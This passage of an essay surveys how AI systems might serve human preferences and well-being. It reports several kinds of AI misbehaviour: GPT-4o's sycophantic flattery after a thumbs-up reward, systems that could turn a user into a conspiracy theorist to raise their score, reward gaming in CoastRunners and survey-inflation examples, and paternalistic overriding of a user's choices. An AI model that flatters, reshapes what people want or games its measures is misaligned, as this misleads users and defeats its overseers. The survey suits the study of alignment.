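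People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but this was not true of replies, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this weighting could explain the mismatch, though they have not tested it experimentally. If they are right, the company could reduce the mismatch by changing the weights while still learning from behaviour. But matching posts to readers' values is an imperfect standard too, because someone who cares about tolerance may have good reason to read about intolerance.

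### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ratings can mislead even when they come from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

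OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the other results. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI withdrew the update partly because of feedback from users after the release, so it was not quite overruling what its users wanted. People may like being told that their plan is brilliant and still not want an assistant that tells everyone so, and a thumbs-up records only that they liked it. But OpenAI did not rely on users alone to decide what had gone wrong. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and it wrote that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

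OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not if an assistant's flattery gradually changed what satisfied them.

### Staying uncertain about what people want

*Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, contains the best-known defence of designing AI systems around preferences. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence about them. By "preferences" he means how a person would rank whole future lives, including everything she cares about. A click or a thumbs-up is therefore only evidence of what the machine should aim at.

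Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people correct it, as Russell and three colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an assistant could close the woman's video feed at eleven each night. It estimates an 80% chance that she would prefer this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she would not, in which case closing the feed would cost her 20. If the assistant simply closes the feed, the expected value is

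0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If it asks first, and she refuses whenever the plan would be bad for her, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

An assistant that was certain of the user's preferences would gain nothing by asking her. The calculation assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that she answers correctly. If the assistant asks in the middle of a video, she may refuse because of the impulse she wants to control.

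Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences, and he wants machines to allow for this by modelling how people make mistakes. But the machine then has to infer both the preferences and the mistakes from the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows how hard this is. A record of someone's behaviour fits both the hypothesis that she pursues her preferences fairly well and the hypothesis that she has the opposite preferences and always acts against them. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, so designers have to add assumptions about which mistakes people make, as economists do when they diagnose the gambler's fallacy.

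Much of the evidence above is compatible with Russell's proposal to aim at people's preferences and use many kinds of evidence to find out what those are. The studies of Twitter and the GPT-4o episode count against a narrower approach, which treats one kind of behaviour or rating as the objective.

Choices may be better evidence than what people say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people guided an AI agent either by writing instructions or by giving it their past choices. Agents given past choices predicted people's choices better, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When an AI system wrote the instructions instead, the gap nearly vanished. The advantage of past choices varied widely between people and seemed largest for those who departed most from the standard theory of rational choice.

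This is good evidence that companies should not rely only on written instructions. But the experiment measured success by how well an agent predicted people's choices, so it could not show whether those choices were good for them. Knowing someone's preferences is also not enough if a model fails to act on them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested language models on medical diagnosis and found significant weaknesses in how the models adopted the trade-offs users asked for.

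### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Uncertainty about a person's preferences is easiest to deal with if those preferences stay the same while the system learns about them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study what happens when preferences change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

In the standard mathematical model, a learning system moves between states by taking actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently under different values of θ.

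In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, and the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total after *n* steps is

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1).

This is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. It will do so even if it reads his preferences correctly and doesn't dislike him, because it then satisfies his new preferences very well.

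Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for such a system.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the preferences Bob has at each step | Rewards converting him |
| Final | By the preferences he ends up with | Ignores his earlier objections altogether |
| Initial | By the preferences he starts with | Can keep him from changing his mind |
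| Natural shifts | By the preferences he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him improve them, and may still influence him |
| Constrained real-time | By his preferences at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Short-sighted | By his present preferences, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
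| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | By every set of preferences he could have, none of which may rank the result below having no system | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Several objectives in the table match the standards we considered for the woman whose doctor offers to replace her ambitions with trivial wishes. The final objective would favour the treatment, the initial one would oppose it, and the one in the last row would give no reason to act. But the doctor had nothing to gain from changing what she wanted, whereas a system with the real-time or final objective can score better by making people easier to satisfy.

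The initial objective can lead a person into a life he dislikes, even though it looks like a safe choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will be unhappy with his life at every step from then on.

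Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it counts the −100 and none of the later gains. But it will show people clickbait, because it also ignores the trust it loses later. A system that plans further ahead avoids clickbait but can gain from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is permanent. A system with the real-time objective that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher after it than it could be without it. The penalty for changing someone comes only once, while the higher scores continue indefinitely. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce obvious flattery but strengthen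 the incentive to change what satisfies people.

These examples are simple, and an incentive to behave this way does not prove that any existing system does. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, some current methods resemble the flawed objectives. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise engagement over time are close to the real-time objective. Training on human comparisons is often close to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

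They also point out that the mathematics may not determine which objective is right. Suppose Bob hates being told to exercise, but comes to enjoy it once he has started, and loses interest again if the reminders stop. The scores could be the same as before, yet many people would now want the system to influence him. To explain the difference, we have to make a value judgement, either that exercise is better for Bob than conspiracy theories or that one kind of influence is more acceptable than the other.

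*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if a system counts as successful whenever it satisfies people's expressed preferences, we can't tell whether it has respected those preferences or shaped them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes the same point about economics, arguing that choices are no longer independent evidence of welfare if an AI system helped to produce them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that a whole population may adapt too slowly to changing circumstances if AI systems tie people closely to their past preferences.

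Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful than their results might suggest. People help friends and children whose preferences change, usually in ways that others find acceptable, and they do it without a general theory. Perhaps designers can build systems that do the same. But people who help well rely on a sense of what is good for the other person and of which kinds of influence are fair.

### Norms for a role

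Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers should stop treating preferences as the target. They call the dominant approach *preferentist* and describe it as a cluster of four theses:

1. People act more or less so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
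3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Most methods assume at least two of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first, arguing that people sometimes can't rank two options because they have no settled way of weighing the values those options serve. No single number can represent such preferences. They reject the second because an agent with gaps in its preferences can still be rational. Their main objection to the third is that people's preferences change and may depend on oppressive conditions.

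Defenders of the fourth thesis can appeal to a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system's preferences do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*U*<sub>*n*</sub>.

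The theorem does not specify the weights, so someone has to decide how much each person counts. It also applies to people's preferences over outcomes, which may not be what raters report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. The answers may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they do not settle whether a company should offer such a model, because the users were not asked to consider the writers.

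Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects can agree on. A tutoring system, for example, would follow the norms of good tutoring. They argue that training on comparisons already works this way. When a contractor judges which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, her judgement is evidence of how well each answer meets a standard, not of which one she would like to receive. This interpretation fits OpenAI's instructions to its contractors better than the idea that the company was collecting their preferences.

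They still see a place for learned rewards in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people know roughly how to weigh cost against quality. A general assistant needs broader norms. They suggest that a good one would:

- admit that it is unsure what a person wants, and not assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another;
- help her to understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best;
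- give her considered values priority over her passing requests where the two conflict;
- let her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating her;
- refuse to help her harm other people.

A norm of this kind can sometimes guide a system without a theory of well-being, because it limits how the system may treat people and leaves them to judge what is good for them. A good travel agent books the trip the customer asked for and warns him about the monsoon, whether or not she thinks travel will do him good. Thoma similarly suggests that a government might defer to people out of respect for their autonomy.

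They also leave much undecided. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Combining everyone's ratings could hide this difference, which supports using separate norms for separate roles. But if the hospital wants one assistant for both, somebody has to decide what to do when the norms conflict. Li also warns that letting communities set the norms may favour those with the time and institutions to take part.

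The norm about changing values is the hardest to apply. If the woman with the video feed tells her assistant that she wants to stop scrolling at eleven, it can remind her at eleven without judging whether scrolling is bad for her. But if, after a year of well-chosen videos, she no longer wants to stop, the assistant has nothing to remind her of, and she may be content. Whether it has been a good assistant depends on which ways of changing her wishes are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that for society to decide.

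## Well-being as an explicit objective for an AI system

A designer who doesn't want to leave the matter to society could tell the assistant what is good for the woman with the video feed. If the designer named goods such as sleep and friendship, the assistant would have a reason to keep reminding her at eleven even after she stopped wanting reminders. Doing so requires a substantive theory of well-being, which most designers have hoped to do without.

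### Six aims for an assistant

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things that designers could align an AI system with. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant at ten in the evening to keep playing videos.

| Aim | What the assistant might do | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Play videos all night, even after she falls asleep | Taking people literally, as in the story of King Midas |
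| Expressed intentions | Play them until she falls asleep | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Play them for two hours, as on other nights | People choose what harms them, and learn to want less when they have little |
| Informed preferences | Stop when she would want it to if she were rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
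| Interests or well-being | Weigh her enjoyment against her sleep | Gives no guidance when people's interests conflict |
| Values | Also consider the baby asleep in the next room | Somebody has to choose the values |

Some philosophers would repair the fourth aim with a richer idea of rationality, which also requires a rational person to have worthwhile ends. On this view, nobody could rationally devote her life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks this idea is too contested to build on, because people disagree about whether reason applies to ends at all, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it supports. He argues that disagreement about well-being is "relatively narrow". Most people accept that it includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships.

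This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a list of goods that most people accept against a disputed philosophical theory of rationality. Theories of well-being are just as disputed, and a list of goods doesn't determine how much sleep an evening's enjoyment is worth. But Gabriel mainly uses well-being to set a limit, which doesn't require weighing goods against each other. He proposes that AI systems should not act in ways that damage human interests. We can agree that an assistant shouldn't encourage a user to stop eating without agreeing on how to trade health against pleasure.

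He finds well-being insufficient as a complete aim. Stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal, or entitle an assistant to help me. He therefore prefers to align AI systems with principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and these could include a concern for well-being.

He later led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report on assistants that plan and act for their users. He and his colleagues describe alignment as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant that keeps a lonely man talking so that he renews his subscription favours the developer, even if he enjoys every conversation. In their chapter on well-being, they review how several disciplines define and measure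 it, and they distinguish what a user wants now from what is good for him in the long run. Their scheme helps a developer see whose claims conflict, but the developer still has to judge how much each claim matters to decide when an assistant favours someone "disproportionately".

### A good pursued to the letter

Suppose a designer gives a very powerful AI system the sole goal of maximizing human happiness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the system could do this by implanting electrodes in people's brains to keep them permanently euphoric. He calls an outcome like this, which satisfies the wording of a goal but not its intent, a *perverse instantiation*.

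Part of this worry has faded, because any good language model can now explain that people who ask for a happy life are not asking for electrodes. But a system can accurately model what people mean and still pursue something else if its training rewarded that. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* also discusses the example on the assumption that engineers have already taught the system our concepts, and finds that the problem remains. If well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, the system that uses electrodes has correctly applied a theory that most of us reject once we see what it implies.

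A system that used the desire theory and maximised satisfied desires could get everyone addicted to Parfit's drug and then supply it for life. A system that maximised knowledge could fill people like Henry with facts about insects. A longer list of goods makes these results less likely, but a system that adds up a score for each good may still give up all of one for a large amount of another.

Gabriel notes that the usual training methods may encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a single numerical reward. That structure suits theories on which we should produce as much good as possible better than it suits the view that people should have *enough* of several goods, or have rights that nobody may trade away.

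The best reply is to build systems that maximise less. One proposal, which Jessica Taylor published in 2016, is the *quantilizer*. Instead of the action with the highest score, it picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the actions a person might take. Suppose people doing a certain task would cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts. Even if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%, the quantilizer will cause one at most

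0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01

of the time, or once in 100 attempts. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might cause one every time. Once in 100 may still be far too often, and the method gives up any excellent plan that no human would think of. It does reduce the harm from naming the wrong good, without requiring anyone to name the right one.

### Measures under pressure

Designers also need a measure of well-being, because a system can't observe it directly. A measure that works well when people have no reason to influence it can fail badly once a system acts to raise it. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers trained an artificial player to get a high score. The player learned to go in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

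Something similar could happen with a survey. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for raising its users' life satisfaction, as they report it. In an hour, the assistant can help someone with a real problem, which raises both her satisfaction and her answer by 0.1 points. Or it can spend the hour cheering her up just before the survey, which raises her answer by 0.3 points and her satisfaction not at all. With ten hours to spend, it has these choices:

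| How it spends ten hours | Rise in her answer | Rise in her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| All on real problems | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each | 2 | 0.5 |
| All on cheering her up | 3 | 0 |

As the survey score rises, the assistant does less good. The survey would have been a perfect measure if the assistant could do nothing except help with real problems.

This is a serious objection to rewarding a system for survey answers, but not a reason to prefer an objective based on preferences. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that a measure of what people like can fail in the same way. With either objective, developers can check the results against a second measure that they don't use in training, much as Levitt asked people's friends how happy they seemed after the coin toss. If users' answers rise by 3 points and their friends notice no change, the company has a reason to investigate.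 This check works only as long as the company doesn't reward the system for the friends' answers too.

### Paternalism

A system that aims at someone's well-being may give her something other than what she asked for. Prinzing describes Bea, who wants a house by the sea, and Abe, who loves her. If Abe thinks the house would be bad for her, his love won't lead him to buy it. Prinzing expects a system that cared about people to behave similarly.

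Abe's refusal is not very troubling, since Bea can still buy the house herself. It would be more troubling if Abe controlled her bank account, as a personal AI agent might. Prinzing replies that autonomy is an important part of well-being, so a system that cared about Bea would be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of the good on her.

This reply depends on how much autonomy counts. Suppose the system estimates that blocking the purchase would reduce Bea's autonomy by 3 points but prevent 5 points' worth of loneliness and debt. If autonomy is one good among others, the system should block the purchase. To rule this out, the designer would have to either make autonomy outweigh everything else or forbid the system to override Bea's decisions about her own life, however good the result. The first option seems wrong as an account of what is good for people. The second is better, and a designer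 can combine it with any theory of well-being. Hausman and McPherson made the same point about governments.

Even under a rule against overriding people, an AI assistant needs some idea of what matters to them or what is good for them. An assistant that never blocks a purchase still has to use such an idea to choose which houses to show Bea and which drawbacks to mention first.

### Whose view of the good

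A designer who specifies what is good for millions of users may impose the values of one company or one period on all of them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks instructing a vastly intelligent machine. They might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. People in the distant future could find our own instructions just as bad.

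Defenders of a named good can answer that people disagree much less about *what* is good for them than about *why* it is good. Prinzing thinks disputes about why may matter little in practice. A system meant to help someone will usually help her accomplish things, whether accomplishment is good in itself or only because it makes people happy.

The answer works for health and friendship, but less well for religion. Prinzing mentions a zealot who forcibly converts people because she sincerely believes it is good for them. He replies that her beliefs about well-being are false, and that she would probably reject them if she didn't believe in an afterlife. That may be so, but then the disagreement is about what is good for people, not just why it is good. Many religious people who would never force anyone to convert share her view that faith is part of a good life. A designer takes a side whether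 or not they include faith on the list.

### What we would want if we knew more

One way to avoid writing the list is to have the system work out what should be on it. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligent system should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He defined this, in part, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. In outline, the system would:

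1. work out what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better understanding and control of herself;
2. find the points on which these improved wishes agree;
3. act on those, and leave the other questions open.

Arbital illustrates the first step with a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. The fridge has no orange juice, but it has lemonade, so you bring that, because your friend would have asked for it if he had known what was there.

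This objective is formal because it names no goods, and Arbital lists Harsanyi's and Railton's theories of idealised desires among those closest to it. But it is not quite a theory of well-being, because Yudkowsky's system would aim at what people would want, including what they would want for others. The person who gave away the last slice of pizza might still want to do so after any amount of reflection, and giving it away would still have been a sacrifice.

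The proposal has one clear advantage over simpler preference objectives, which is that people can't change what is right by changing what they want. Arbital gives the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. Taking the pill would not make murder right, because the standard is fixed by your mind as it is now, extended by knowledge and argument. Similarly, if a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his later enthusiasm doesn't count in the system's favor. Bob can still change his mind for good reasons, which an objective tied to his initial preferences might have prevented.

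To apply this, the system has to tell good reasons from bad ones. Arbital says that some sequence of images or arguments might "hack" a person's brain, and it excludes such changes by using the standards we would endorse for separating valid arguments from mere persuasion. The designer therefore has to decide that our standards should govern, though she doesn't have to supply them. People also have different standards, and learning more might make both someone who trusts scripture and someone who trusts statistics more confident.

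Self-control raises the same difficulty. Arbital acknowledges that the idea "raises further questions about which parts of the self" should control the others. Extending the woman's wish to stop scrolling would make her disciplined, while extending her enjoyment of the videos might free her of pointless guilt. Yudkowsky answers that she should become more the person she wishes she were. This favours her wish over her habit, as Kleinberg and colleagues did when they sided with the reflective self.

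The second step also requires someone to decide whose wishes to include, such as those of children or people not yet born, and how much agreement is enough. Prinzing describes the threshold as everyone, "or maybe just most" people. If 95% of idealised people would want to end factory farming and 5% would not, a system that requires unanimity would leave the farms open, while one that requires 90% agreement would close them. Leaving the threshold undecided is also a decision, because the farms keep operating in the meantime.

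The first of Prinzing's two main objections is that the calculation is hopelessly complex, because the system would have to model how eight billion people would think after years of imaginary learning. Bostrom had replied that a superintelligence could make good guesses, since we can already guess that people would rather have rich and happy descendants than have everyone sit in a dark room in pain. Prinzing thinks the stakes require more precision, and adds that the system would have no examples to learn from because nobody has ever seen an extrapolated volition.

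Prinzing's other objection is that idealised people may agree on little beyond food, shelter and companionship. A hermit and a hedge fund manager want different economies, and a neo-Nazi's wishes may remain hostile however much he learns. The system would then be unable to act on most important questions. Prinzing concedes that the hermit and the manager might agree to live in separate places, but doubts that everyone would accept such a compromise.

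The second objection seems stronger. A better computer could improve the guesses, but it couldn't create agreement where there is none. But Yudkowsky wanted the system to stay out of disputes so that no group could use it to impose its values on everyone else. A designer who wants it to settle those disputes has to give it some other standard, and people on the losing side could fairly ask where that standard came from.

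### Telling a system to love us

Prinzing proposes instructing the system to love humanity. He means the kinds of love that psychologists call *companionate*, as between close friends, and *compassionate*, as towards someone in distress, rather than romantic love. In studies he cites, people consistently describe companionate love as involving trust, care, honesty, friendship and respect. In a 2010 study by Kathleen Hegi and Raymond Bergner, people found it "very contradictory" to say that someone loved a person but was not invested in that person's well-being for her own sake.

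So the instruction makes well-being the aim but leaves the system to find out what well-being is. It is less specific than an objective list, which names the goods, and more specific than Yudkowsky's proposal, which doesn't mention well-being. Someone who loves a person treats her wishes as evidence of what is good for her, as in Hausman's evidential account. Abe can therefore know that Bea wants the house and still doubt that she should have it.

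Prinzing thinks his instruction is also better than telling the system to "promote human well-being", because "promote" could mean raising the total, raising the level of the worst-off person, or getting everyone above some threshold. Love also rules out some ways of treating a person, even to benefit others. Killing a healthy person and using his organs to save five others would be hard to reconcile with loving him. Nobody can write down the procedure people follow when they love someone, but a system could learn from the many loving relationships that exist, while it would have no examples of extrapolated volitions to learn from.

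The instruction still depends on value judgements. A designer must decide whom the system should love. Prinzing is inclined to say all persons, but whether that includes fetuses or animals is morally disputed, and he suggests asking the superintelligence to work it out. The system should love everyone equally, so it would not ruin Bea just because Abe hates her. But equal love doesn't determine whether it should spend an hour helping Abe with his career or Bea with her illness.

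Loving people also disagree about how to treat those they love. As Prinzing says, a father who wants his daughter to flourish may take an active part in her life or step back and let her struggle, depending on what he believes she needs. If some of the relationships the system learns from are overprotective, somebody has to recognise them as bad examples. Most of these relationships also involve either two people who can argue on fairly equal terms or a child who will grow up, and a relationship between humanity and a superintelligence would involve neither.

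Prinzing expects a superintelligence to have better-informed views about well-being than we do. That expectation is reasonable for matters of fact, such as whether people adapt to commuting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it for questions of value: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." A hedonist and a desire theorist who both knew everything about Freud's last months could still disagree about whether he should have taken the painkillers.

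### What two companies tell their models

AI companies already give their models written guidance about people's well-being. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is one of the more explicit examples. The company wants Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the goals behind the request, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term flourishing.

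Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to.

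This treats preferences as evidence of well-being, or at least as something different from it. But Anthropic uses two standards to judge what is good for a person. The first is formal: reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The second is humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which resembles Hausman's platitudes and counts flattery and isolation as harmful and honesty and human connection as good. The two standards usually agree, but a man who has thought carefully about it may prefer Claude to human company. Claude would then go along with him under the first standard but encourage him to see people under the second. Where a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Anthropic says Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy, which is a judgement about how to treat people and doesn't imply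 that the choice is good for her.

OpenAI is more reluctant to make its models pursue anyone's good. In its March 2026 explanation of its approach, it says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. It says that training models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, made as many rules as possible easy for users to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

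OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec in October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, so an instruction is evidence with special authority. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference inferred from earlier conversations may never override an explicit instruction of the same or a higher level, and the model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model also should not infer that someone wants a one-sided answer merely from what it expects that person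 to like hearing.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on obedience and paternalism in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. Yudkowsky's proposal also uses a person's informed wishes, but OpenAI's model presents the information and lets the actual person respond, so nobody has to calculate what an idealised version of her would say. The drawback is that she may answer while she is still angry.

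On OpenAI's account, the instructions are evidence of what a person values, which may not be the same as her well-being. The company is therefore closer to Haybron and Tiberius, who want officials to defer to people's own values, than to Hausman. It still judges what is good for people when it decides what counts as harm. It has also said that it intends to optimise answers for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", which requires someone to decide what time is beneficial.

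Earlier versions of the Spec had a section headed "Love humanity". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has largely removed it along with other guidance on style, and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also thinks the new version widens the contrast with Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue more and rules of action less. The removal fits OpenAI's view that a model should not pursue humanity's good on its own initiative. It is harder to say whether the removal changes how the models behave, since OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

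### Scoring models on human flourishing

Other organisations have listed specific goods and tested how well models serve them. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), by Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues at the technology company Gloo, introduced a benchmark with seven dimensions: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. The first six come from a Harvard research programme on flourishing, and Gloo, which makes software for churches and other faith communities, added the seventh.

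The benchmark contains 1,229 questions. Some have correct answers, and other language models act as judges of the rest, scoring a reply on other relevant dimensions as well as its own. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven results, that is, the seventh root of their product. Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 10 on faith. The ordinary average is 70, but the geometric mean is

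(80<sup>6</sup> × 10)<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 59.

A model therefore can't make up for a low score in one part of life with high scores in the others. Of the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues tested, the best scored 72 out of 100. The models were weakest on faith, character and meaning.

Preferences have almost no role here, either as well-being itself or as evidence of it. The researchers decided what flourishing includes, and a model gets the same score whether or not its users care about all seven dimensions. The geometric mean makes this more contentious. It is a sensible way to prevent a system from sacrificing people's health to their finances, but a model that serves an atheist well can score 59 instead of 80 because of its answers to questions about God. A low faith score may show that a model ignores something important to many people, or only that it doesn't raise religion with people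 who haven't mentioned it.

HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, has eight principles, including respect for users' attention, meaningful choice and long-term well-being. The principles call for respecting people's choices but don't define people's good by them. The developers tested leading models on about 800 situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. They ran each test with the models' ordinary settings, with an instruction to put well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. The models did better when told to put well-being first, and most became actively harmful when told to disregard it. The results suggest that for many models, concern for well-being was a default that a company using the model could turn off with a short instruction.

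Both benchmarks score what models write, not whether anyone's life went better afterwards. A reply can mention friends, exercise and a sense of purpose and still be useless to the person who reads it, and training a model to score well would reward it for mentioning them every time. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers would have to assign people at random to different models and follow them for months. They would also have to decide whether to measure well-being by asking participants how satisfied they were, which model they would choose to keep, or how often they had seen their friends.
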